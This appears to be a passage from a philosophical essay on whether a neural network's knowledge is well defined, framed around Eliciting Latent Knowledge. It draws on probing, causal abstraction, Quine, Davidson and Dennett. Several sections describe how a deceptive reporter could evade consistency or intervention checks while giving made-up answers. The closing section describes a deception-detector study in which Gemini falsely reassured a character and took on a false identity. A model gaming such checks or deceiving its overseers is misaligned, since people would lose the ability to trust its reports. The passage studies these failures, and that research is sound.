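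Pimentel and colleagues saw this difficulty and recommended that researchers work out how to define ease of extraction, mentioning usable information as a possible attempt. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with a simpler system that gives each word the same representation in every sentence. In theory, BERT's representations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as the simpler system's. But in six of the languages BERT's estimated advantage was negative, because the probes had to learn from limited data. The measurement therefore still depended on what the probes reading the representations could learn.

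Control tasks have problems of their own. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that representations can't help with a control task because its tags are random. If the probe learned the random tags without help from the representations, it should be able to learn them from any representations.

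Nobody has settled the dispute since, but practice has changed a little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. Some researchers now design controls to test a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outscored this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on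 a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position. It doesn't show how strong a probe can be before we should stop crediting the model with the probe's success. I doubt any control task could show that, because a control can only rule out explanations its designer thought of.

### Reporters that supply the structure themselves

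A reporter for ELK is a kind of strong probe, with the added danger that training may reward it for looking trustworthy. Christiano and colleagues consider a check based on consistency across many situations. Suppose some plans have an innocent-looking property, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, that helps to corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance. People don't see why the property matters, and would give tampering a 1% chance.

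The human simulator sees predicted videos in which the diamond looks safe about half the time, and explains them as a person would. Either tampering or a successful defence is enough to explain such a video, so it seldom needs to suppose both. It therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases, a safe diamond in about 25%, and both in only 0.5%. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in 0.5%, which is what independence predicts. A strange negative correlation between the two reports would therefore identify the human simulator.

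A more elaborate reporter can start from the human simulator's answers, search for properties that would produce such correlations, and adjust its answers to remove them, which would let it pass the check without translating anything. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, though they call their argument far from watertight. If they are right, a strong reader's coherent story about the diamond may come entirely from the reader and not from the network.

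### Knowing for one purpose and not another

So far the reader has been outside the network, but philosophers have found a similar relativity within a single mind. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H. When asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he struggles and can't come up with it. A phone book has the same limitation. It contains every listing in the neighbourhood, but finding the owner of a given number means going through hundreds of pages.

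Does Jack believe that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden? A plain yes predicts that he can answer both questions, and a plain no predicts that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo instead use an access table, which lists the situations in which an agent might need information and says what is available in each. They call these situations elicitation conditions. Although they write about people, the vault predictor could have a table too:

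| Elicitation condition | Accessible information |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the video | A robber will put a screen in front of the camera |
| Answering a question about the diamond | None |

On this picture, ELK's task is to make the information in the first row available in the second. That goal is clear enough, and it doesn't require deciding whether the predictor knows about the screen in some sense that covers both rows.

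Elga and Rayo's table requires a way of dividing up its rows. If every wording of every question had its own row, the table would list everything the agent does and explain nothing. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. They leave open whether each agent has one correct table or only more and less useful ones. The second option would help the sceptic, though forecasting a video and answering a question are different tasks on any sensible division.

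A more serious problem arises within a single row. Elga and Rayo favour a version of the theory in which the information in each row obeys the laws of probability, so the row also contains whatever follows from that information. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* sets out the objection that someone may easily see that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, without seeing that the first entails the third. If the two easy entailments are available in the same row, the theory implies that the difficult entailment is too.

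This would be a serious problem for a predictor. In public-key encryption, the public key and the encrypted message together determine the original message, although finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. A predictor that used both would then have the original message in the same row, which is the same problem we had with the ideal reader.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, thinks such models go wrong by leaving out how agents store and retrieve information. A poor chess player who allows a checkmate in two moves may know every relevant fact about the pieces but fail to put them together. People can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and dividing the mind into compartments does not by itself explain this. Schwarz would like a model of retrieval that doesn't depend on the details of an agent's architecture, but is not sure that one exists. A principled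 definition of what a network knows needs such a model of retrieval, because the definition has to apply to any network.

### Which notion of knowledge matters for risk

Contextualists hold that the standard for applying the word "knows" depends on the conversation. A mathematician may say over lunch that everyone knows a conjecture is true, but say in a lecture that nobody knows it because there is no proof. People sometimes also use the word for things that turned out to be false, as in "I knew she was abroad, until she walked in".

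Contextualism may well be right about how people talk about knowledge, but researchers would still have to choose a standard. For ELK, the sensible choice is the notion of knowledge that is relevant to the danger, though it isn't obvious in advance which notion that is.

The vault example suggests an answer. The plan with the screen gets a good predicted video because the predictor took the screen into account. Only information that affects a forecast can therefore explain why the search favoured a disastrous plan, although people might still want other information from the activations. This favours the first row of the access table over counting everything a skilled outsider could extract.

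It also makes the dilemma about probes less symmetrical than it looked. If a strong reporter works out a truth that the predictor never did, the owners of the diamond are no worse off. The danger to them is a reporter that leaves out something the predictor was using. The difficulty with strong reporters is that training may produce one that gives made-up answers. That is a reason to distrust them, but not a reason to think there is no fact about what the predictor was using.

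### Relative but objective

A passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves at 30. The passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Velocity depends on the frame of reference, but it is not a matter of opinion, because once we choose a frame, everyone who measures correctly gets the same answer.

Usable information is objective in the same way. For given activations, a given class of readers and a given range of situations, it has one correct value. The "observer" is a set of functions, so the amount of information usable by linear readers does not depend on how well equipped a research team is. Xu and colleagues also prove bounds on the likely error of an estimate from a finite sample, provided the class of readers is not too complex. The sceptic's argument therefore fails as it stands, because there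 can be a fact about usable information even though it is relative to a class of readers.

The comparison with velocity is imperfect, because someone who knows a velocity in one frame and how the frames move can calculate it in any other, whereas someone who knows that linear readers get 0 bits can infer almost nothing about what two-layer readers get. An order to drive at 30 metres per second also makes sense without mentioning a frame, because everyone takes it to mean relative to the road. An order to report what the predictor knows needs a similar default, a class of readers that the task itself makes the natural choice.

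### Whether ELK picks out a reader

The obvious way to exclude the ideal reader is to limit computation. Christiano and colleagues want a model that answers questions but takes about as much computation to train as the original model and runs in about the same time. If the predictor receives a coded message that it has no practical way to decode, a reporter within these limits can't decode it either, and nobody would call the reporter dishonest for not revealing the message's contents.

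But the limit still allows many classes of reader. "About as much" could mean 1% more or 20% more, and the size of the allowance also depends on the predictor. If a forecast takes $10^{15}$ operations, 1% of that is $10^{13}$, which may be enough for a reporter to do some physics calculations itself. A limit on running time also does little to stop a reporter from memorising a huge table of answers, since lookups are quick.

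Even a very tight limit on the reader's computation wouldn't separate what the predictor has worked out from what it could have worked out. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses a machine imagined by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. It receives two whole numbers, and two unconnected components each work out whether a different one is odd. Together these results determine whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't act on that until someone adds a third component that computes their exclusive-or. An outside reader could compute it in one trivial operation. So under such a limit we would still credit the two-component machine with information about the sum that, on Stalnaker's view, it cannot access.

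A better candidate for the reader is the rest of the network. The predictor's later layers use the activations of earlier ones to produce a video, and how they use them doesn't depend on who examines the predictor. This proposal also explains some of the appeal of linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of activations, as units in many networks do in their first step. On this proposal, Stalnaker's machine gets access to the sum when it gets the third component, and the vault predictor has access to the screen if its later layers use a feature that tracks the screen. That is close to what the 2021 criteria require.

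The proposal has to concern what the later layers actually compute. If it concerned what they could compute with different weights, we would have to say how different, and we would again be choosing a class arbitrarily. But the later layers compute a video, not an answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" We still need a translation from the network's variables into human ones to say which of the quantities they use stands for the diamond. If any translation is allowed, the later layers could count as using almost anything.

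## The argument that too many interpretations fit the same network

Suppose two reporters read the same activations in the vault predictor. One translates a certain pattern as "the diamond is in the room", and the other as "the camera will show a diamond". Both translations fit everything anyone has checked. A sceptic claims that such rival translations always exist and that nothing in the network makes one of them correct. If so, there is no fact about what the predictor's states mean, and therefore none about what it knows. Two researchers with complete access to the network could disagree without either being wrong.

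### Translating a language from scratch

The argument is older than neural networks. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language for the first time. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "attached rabbit parts" also fits, because wherever there is a rabbit there are attached rabbit parts. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but would first have to translate the words for "same" and "one", and different translations of those words can make either reading fit. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, with no further fact about which manual is right.

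"Gavagai" is still true in the same situations under each of these manuals. Quine thought short sentences about things in plain view were the easiest to translate, and he expected more trouble with the words inside them and with theoretical sentences. Sentences about the diamond fall somewhere between the easy and hard kinds, because the diamond is an ordinary object but nobody can see whether it is there in the cases that matter for ELK.

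In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter with no prior knowledge of a speaker's language could come to understand the speaker. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts in which circumstances, but what the speaker accepts depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter reads the speaker as mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He accepted that several interpretations would remain, but compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

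Charity can favour the wrong answer in ELK. When a robber's screen fools people into thinking the diamond is safe, the most charitable reading of the predictor on that case alone is that it also believes the diamond is safe, which is what the human simulator would report. Davidson applied charity to a speaker's beliefs as a whole, and a reading of the predictor would also have to make sense of its accurate forecasts. But an interpreter who is wrong about the diamond cannot rely on charity to correct the mistake.

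### A rock that runs any program

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation. As Shagrir recounts, Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which.

Putnam did not spell out what it takes to realise an automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, thinks the argument fails but also works out what it requires. On his reconstruction, a system implements an automaton without inputs over some period if we can label its physical states with the automaton's states so that, whenever one physical state causes another, the automaton's rule leads from the first label to the second.

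Such labels are easy to find for a rock. Putnam argued that a rock never returns to exactly the same state, because outside forces constantly disturb it. Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be its states at four successive moments. Suppose a switching machine alternates between states A and B forever, while a stopping machine goes from A to B to C and then stays in C.

| Moment | Physical state of the rock | Label for the switching machine | Label for the stopping machine |
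|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p_1$ | A | A |
| 2 | $p_2$ | B | B |
| 3 | $p_3$ | A | C |
| 4 | $p_4$ | B | C |

Each physical state causes the next, and the labels in each column change as that machine's rule requires. The rock therefore implements both machines, and we could add a column for any other machine in the same way. If running the right program were enough to know something, the rock would know anything we chose.

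### What would have happened otherwise

The standard reply, which Chalmers developed, is that the labels cover only what the rock actually did, while an automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If the sun had warmed the rock at the second moment, the rock would have entered a state with no label, and it might not then have followed the rule.

The problem becomes much larger for a machine that takes inputs. With two possible inputs at each of four steps, there are 16 possible histories, and the rock has gone through only one of them. Chalmers also requires each of the machine's components to correspond to a distinct part of the physical system, and the causal relations between those parts to match the machine's rule. He concludes that the conditions for implementing a given automaton are very demanding. A laptop running the program meets them, but a rock does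 not.

A system can meet the condition for more than one automaton, which Shagrir regards as a problem that remains after Chalmers's reply. For example, an electronic gate's wires might each carry a low, medium or high voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only "high" as 1, the gate computes AND. If we count "medium" as 1 too, it computes OR. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input, and neither needs a strange mapping.

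### Any algorithm in any network

Chalmers's requirement is hard to test on a rock but easy to test on a neural network, because researchers can run the network on any input and overwrite any activation. They often use a framework called causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm. An alignment map, which must be invertible, converts a layer's activations into new variables, some of which represent the algorithm's intermediate steps.

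Suppose a language model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". A possible algorithm first works out whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name. To test whether the model implements this algorithm, researchers run the model on this sentence and on another in which the first-named friend is the giver. They copy the value of the inner variable for the giver's position from the second run into the first. If the model implements the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". Intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

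*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that the right setting of any layer's activations can produce any possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

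The result holds, roughly, because a powerful enough map can identify exactly which input the network received, as the ideal reader of BERT's representations can. For each swap, the map can then produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. It works like an enormous lookup table. This resembles labelling the rock, except that the table also gets the counterfactuals right. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore call this a stronger triviality argument than the ones philosophers already had.

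Such maps also exist in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia language models and reached 100% intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model they tried, with 410 million parameters, starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the beginning. So a perfect score from an unrestricted map is almost no evidence of what the model is doing. Linear maps approached a perfect score only as the model learned the task.

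Linear maps alone can miss information, just as weak probes can, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

### How many explanations one small network has

One algorithm could compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs by checking that at least one of them is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same output, but they use different intermediate steps.

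In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR by itself. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its units as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

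They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might implement them. They found 159 mappings with perfect intervention accuracy, with some for each algorithm. So passing the causal test did not show which algorithm the network was using.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but using more than four functions did not reduce it significantly further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

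These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Fewer interpretations might fit larger networks that do more, but the results so far give no reason to assume this.

### Whether a faithful explanation is well defined

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that a network that generalises must have learned some of the structure in its data, so an explanation can be right or wrong about what the network learned. They call the ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of this learned structure its "ur-explanation", and argue that it is unique.

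On their definition, an explanation is faithful to a model over a range of data to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's activations at that layer. This is more demanding than predicting the model's outputs. Two algorithms for XOR may predict a network's outputs equally well, but if only one gives intermediate values that match the network's, that one is more faithful.

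This gives interpretability research a target inside the network, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic. The definition compares an explanation's values with the model's activations. An explanation that people can use has values such as "the diamond is in the room", and turning these into numbers requires a map, which the definition doesn't specify. Someone who describes the electronic gate as AND and someone who describes it as OR can agree on every voltage, so matching the voltages would not favour either description.

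Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, including how much precision the interpreter wants and how the interpreter measures it. They warn that a model might rely on "alien concepts", which no human could understand. They hope that important alien concepts are rare or absent, but present this as a conjecture. Their definition may settle how well a given explanation fits a network, but it doesn't guarantee that there is an explanation in human terms that fits well.

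### When the predictor reasons backwards

Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* treats ELK as a problem about meaning, with the reporter in the position of Davidson's interpreter. Philosophers sometimes suppose that this interpreter knows all the physical facts. Demski objects that this assumes a description of reality from the start, because we would have to say what form those facts take. He instead imagines an ordinary person, Alice, trying to decide which of Bob's beliefs are true. Alice can compare Bob's beliefs only with her own, so she needs a shared language that she can translate both into. In ELK, the reporter has to translate the predictor's private variables into a language that people share.

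Demski considers correspondence under intervention as one possible test of whether the translation is correct. A computer model of a hurricane corresponds to the real one if changing the air pressure at one point in the model has the same consequences as making that change in the atmosphere would. For ELK, we could penalise a reporter whenever its translation fails this test. People are often unsure what causes what, so we would average the penalty over the causal models they find plausible, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

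This works for a predictor that simulates the world forwards, from causes to effects, but it fails for one that reasons from effects back to causes. Suppose the opening footage shows a scratched lock, and the predictor infers that a burglar came last night. The burglar caused the scratches, but in the network the activation for the scratches came first and caused the activation for the burglar. If we overwrite the burglar activation so that it means "no burglar", the scratch activation stays the same, even though there would have been no scratches without a burglar. So the translation fails the test even though it is clearly right.

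A correct causal model inside the predictor does not prevent this. Demski's example is a Bayes net whose arrows match the real causes. If the predictor samples from the net by starting with the causes and working forwards to their effects, its computation corresponds to the world. But it could instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that repeatedly revises its guess about each variable based on the others. Guesses about effects then influence guesses about their causes, so the computation no longer corresponds to the world.

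We could test a reporter by asking what the predictor would conclude if there had been no burglar. The reporter would have to modify the predictor to assume this, then answer further questions by reading the modified predictor. Demski describes how a bad reporter could pass this test. It uses part of the predictor as a notepad, writes "no burglar" there, and later answers from a model of human reasoning that takes the note into account. Such a reporter would look suspicious because it reads the same place whatever the question, but Demski leaves open whether this is enough to catch it.

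The failure of this test helps the sceptic less than it may seem to. We could tell that the test was wrong about the burglar because we had other grounds for the translation: the activation goes along with burglaries across many inputs, and the forecast depends on it. So the example shows that a translation can be correct without correspondence under intervention, but it doesn't show that there is no correct translation.

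### Rivals that disappear under reasonable limits

Many of the rival interpretations pass only because the test is lenient. The rock no longer implements every automaton once its labels must also cover what it would have done under other conditions. The lookup tables handle those conditions better, but they have trouble with new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its intervention accuracy was low. They describe the map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting.

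Geiger and colleagues argue that success on new inputs should matter because people almost never want to explain only past behaviour. They also want to know what the system will do next. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces, with both pairs matching or both differing. If she has learned a general method, she should be able to do the same with arrows. An interpretation built from variables the system actually uses can support such predictions, but a contrived one probably can't. Geiger and colleagues still accept that a contrived mapping counts as implementation in a minimal sense. They also expect the right limits on mappings to vary between systems and tasks, so they do not offer one rule for every network.

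We can apply this test in the vault without knowing where the diamond is. An interpretation of the predictor implies how its forecasts should change when someone alters a plan or overwrites an activation, and researchers can check whether the forecasts change that way.

Allowing only linear maps doesn't rule out every bad interpretation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. But a linear map can combine it with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined variable between a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as though the model made verbs agree with gender.

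Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the same kind of thing in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used a nearly rotational linear map to find a variable for carrying a one in two-digit addition, a step other researchers had proposed as a plausible part of how models add. The variable behaved correctly under swaps, yet when they removed the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using those dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

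The false features also differed from genuine ones in their geometry. In a genuine case of verb agreement, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the false cases, the two kinds of sentence were separate from each other, but both lay in a region where the output did not change, and only an intervention moved them out of it. So the rival interpretation passed the usual test, but other facts about the network counted against it. *Parasite Features* is therefore better evidence that the test is weak than that there is no fact about which interpretation is correct. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in a network each variable is represented.

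### Whether the remaining rivals disagree about the diamond

Some rival interpretations remain after all of this. Suppose the vault has two alarms, and a unit in the predictor has an activation equal to the number of alarms that have gone off. The unit stands for "at least one alarm has gone off" if we draw a line between 0 and 1, and for "both alarms have gone off" if we draw it between 1 and 2. Choices like this one help explain why Méloux and colleagues found so many interpretations of each circuit.

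When only one alarm has gone off, one reading gives "yes" and the other gives "no". Both are true because they answer different questions. A reporter can use the higher line to tell whether both alarms have gone off, without anyone having to decide what the unit really stands for. Quine's rabbits and Davidson's temperature scales are harmless for the same reason. If one interpreter describes the predictor in terms of a diamond and another in terms of carbon atoms arranged in a crystal, they will still agree about whether a thief has taken the diamond.

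"The diamond is in the room" and "the camera will show a diamond" are more troublesome, since only the second is true when a robber has taken the diamond and put up a screen that shows one. The second translation isn't contrived, because a predictor of videos may well have a simple variable for what the camera will show, and use it constantly. Limits on the complexity of maps would not stop a reporter from reading this variable whenever someone asks about the diamond.

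What people mean by "diamond" does count against translating it as the variable for what the camera will show. People expect a diamond in the room to press down on its stand and to be visible if the screen rips. A translation should preserve these connections as well as match one word to one variable, and the camera variable lacks them. To forecast an empty stand, as in the earlier case of the ripped screen, the network must rely on some other feature, which is a better candidate for the diamond's position.

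If the diamond's absence made no difference to anything the predictor computed, there might be no such candidate, but there would also be little reason to say that the predictor knew about the theft. The sceptic's argument is strongest when there is a severe ontology mismatch, in which the predictor uses information about the theft but no translation preserves the human connections well. Several translations might then be about equally good but imply different locations for the diamond.

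Nobody has ruled this out, but the experiments do not provide an example. The rival explanations of the XOR networks differ about inner steps, and those networks have no hidden object whose location they could differ on. To use the argument against ELK, a sceptic would need a predictor that clearly uses the fact that the diamond is missing, and a translation that passes every reasonable test but places the diamond in the room. Such a case would be hard to construct, because any evidence that the predictor was using that fact would also be evidence against the translation.

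## The argument that knowledge is only a useful way of describing behaviour

Someone playing against a chess program may think "it knows its rook is in danger" and correctly predict its next move. This can work even if no part of the program represents the danger to the rook. A sceptic can argue that, in the same way, saying the vault predictor "knows about the screen" helps us anticipate its forecasts, but no fact about its internals makes the description true. If so, the activations contain no knowledge for a reporter to find, which would explain why so many translations of them seem to fit.

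### Three ways to predict what a system will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we find out what the system is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore what it is made of and assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, we can no longer assume this and have to return to the physical stance. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

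Dennett's first rule for attributing beliefs is to include every truth that matters to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion. This rule gives a fairly clear answer for the predictor. The predictor can work out from the opening footage and the plan that a robber will put up a screen, and the screen affects the video it has to forecast. We should therefore credit it with the belief that there will be a screen, and with a belief about the diamond wherever the diamond's position affects the video.

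But the strategy also works on thermostats, and an electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground. Such cases make the strategy look like a mere figure of speech, but Dennett holds that belief is perfectly objective, although we can detect it only by using the strategy. In his view, any system for which the strategy gives many reliable predictions really is a believer.

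Later in the essay, he imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth using only physics. An Earthling overhears a woman on the phone learning that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but has no idea how the Earthling did it so easily, having missed something in the world that makes the easy prediction work.

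### Beliefs as patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tries to say what the Martian has missed. He prints pictures of 900 dots in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, forming five black squares, and then adds different amounts of random noise. To send a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It is usually cheaper to send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. If each dot independently has a probability $p$ of being an exception, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about

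$$900\,H(p)\ \text{bits, where}\ H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are exceptions, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% it is 900, so the pattern no longer saves any bits.

For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody can find that description. In his example, people immediately see black squares in an array of dots because of how their eyes work. They would miss the squares if they saw the same dots as a string of digits, but the pattern would still be there. He thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do. "She wants coffee and thinks the café is open" replaces a very long description of her movements, though with some mistakes.

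This test is generous because any description that saves space passes. Two people could therefore attribute different sets of beliefs to the same system to describe its behaviour, each with its own errors, and both would have found a real pattern. Millhouse (2021) thinks it is unclear how much realism Dennett's account involves, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. This test would count against the huge lookup tables that can match any algorithm to any network.

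### Fiction, pattern or interpretation

People often run together three positions about belief. They have different consequences for ELK.

On the first view, belief is a useful fiction. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of a consensus he saw emerging among philosophers. The consensus was that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, but in practice we cannot do without talking about them. The sketch borrows from Quine, who called such talk "essentially dramatic". According to Dennett, Richard Rorty comes close to this position because he places the pattern only in the eyes of the beholders. Paul Churchland goes further and denies that there are beliefs at all.

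Dennett himself holds the second position, that a belief is a real pattern which an observer can detect. He calls it mild realism and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find an object's centre of gravity by cutting it open, but physicists who calculate with it get correct results. He contrasts centres of gravity with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. This point is defined just as exactly, but scientists have no use for it.

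Interpretationists hold the third position, that a system's beliefs are whatever the best rational interpretation assigns to it. Davidson is the standard example, because he made charity part of what it is to have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. They count Dennett as an interpretationist too, and in 1981 Dennett accepted both that label and "realist". He differs from other interpretationists mainly in emphasis, since he starts from a regularity that exists even if nobody interprets it, while they start from the standards of a good interpretation.

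Only the first position directly supports the sceptic's claim that there is no fact about what the predictor knows. Even then, fictions have standards of correctness, by which Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street and not in Paris. If "it believes the diamond is gone" predicts the forecasts better than "it believes the diamond is safe", a fictionalist can ask a reporter to give the first description. On the other two positions, there is a fact about what the predictor believes as long as one pattern or interpretation is clearly the best. But that fact is about the predictor's behaviour, including what it would do in other circumstances, and a reporter may not find it recorded anywhere inside the predictor.

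### The word "belief" applied to language models

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) does not object to the intentional stance as shorthand. Saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park misleads nobody. He worries more about language models because their fluency tempts people to take the shorthand literally. He argues that a bare model only estimates which words are likely to come next. It may answer "Burundi" when someone asks which country lies south of Rwanda, but knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing where Burundi is. He adds that the bare model's inner mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, because it cannot check its words against an outside reality.

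Some readers took this to mean that a next-word predictor could never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading. He thinks the word "believes" becomes more appropriate by stages. A chatbot behaves, but it can't check whether a pot is full of water. The word fits better for a system that takes in images, better still for one that can search the web or run code, and better again for one that controls a robot. By this standard, the whole SmartVault, with its cameras and actuators, is a better candidate for having beliefs than the predictor inside it, which only turns an input into a forecast. But someone who refuses to say that the predictor "believes" anything can still ask whether its forecast depends on the screen, which is the question that matters for ELK.

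Lederman and Mahowald think some behaviour of language models is hard to explain without attributing beliefs and intentions to them. Their opponents regard a language model as a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, that passes on what people have written. On that view, a name in the model's output refers to somebody only because people had already used it for that person.

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them, and state facts about them without revealing who they were. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although probably no one had ever used it for him. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. If interpretationism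 is true, the success of that explanation is evidence that the model has intentions, so anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that the model has them.

They consider other sources for the name's reference, such as the intentions of the model's creators, the user or the reader. They find difficulties with all of these but think the reader is the most promising. A more deflationary possibility is that the model had nobody in mind when it wrote "Marion Starlight" and settled on Robespierre only as the facts accumulated. We can't tell from a single transcript which happened. We could restart the model many times just after the name and see whether the facts always fit the same person, but even if they did, we wouldn't know whether the model had chosen him in advance or just tends to end up with him. So the example is better evidence that models have *some*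 intentions than of what those intentions are.

### Unknown goals and played roles

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) needed to know what particular models believe, because it is hard to test a detector of deliberate deception without clear examples of honest and deceptive models. They take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief.

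Knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us infer the third. When a hungry dog watches an unattended plate, we can guess what it wants, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. Smith and colleagues point out that "reduce training loss" is probably too abstract a goal to help us infer what the model believes. Similarly, evolution favours animals that leave many descendants, but the dog watching the plate is not thinking about descendants.

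Roles make this harder. In one test scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. It assured the President that all was well, but wrote the scene like fiction, with stage directions about its posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked who had probably written prompts of this kind, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The false assurance may therefore have been part of a story rather than a lie. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. It was very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, and they concluded that the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

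Someone who takes the intentional stance can account for one change of belief. But if almost any change of context may alter a model's beliefs, we can't use its behaviour in one conversation to find out what it believes in another. We also can't easily find actions that contradict what a chatbot says, because it does little except say things.

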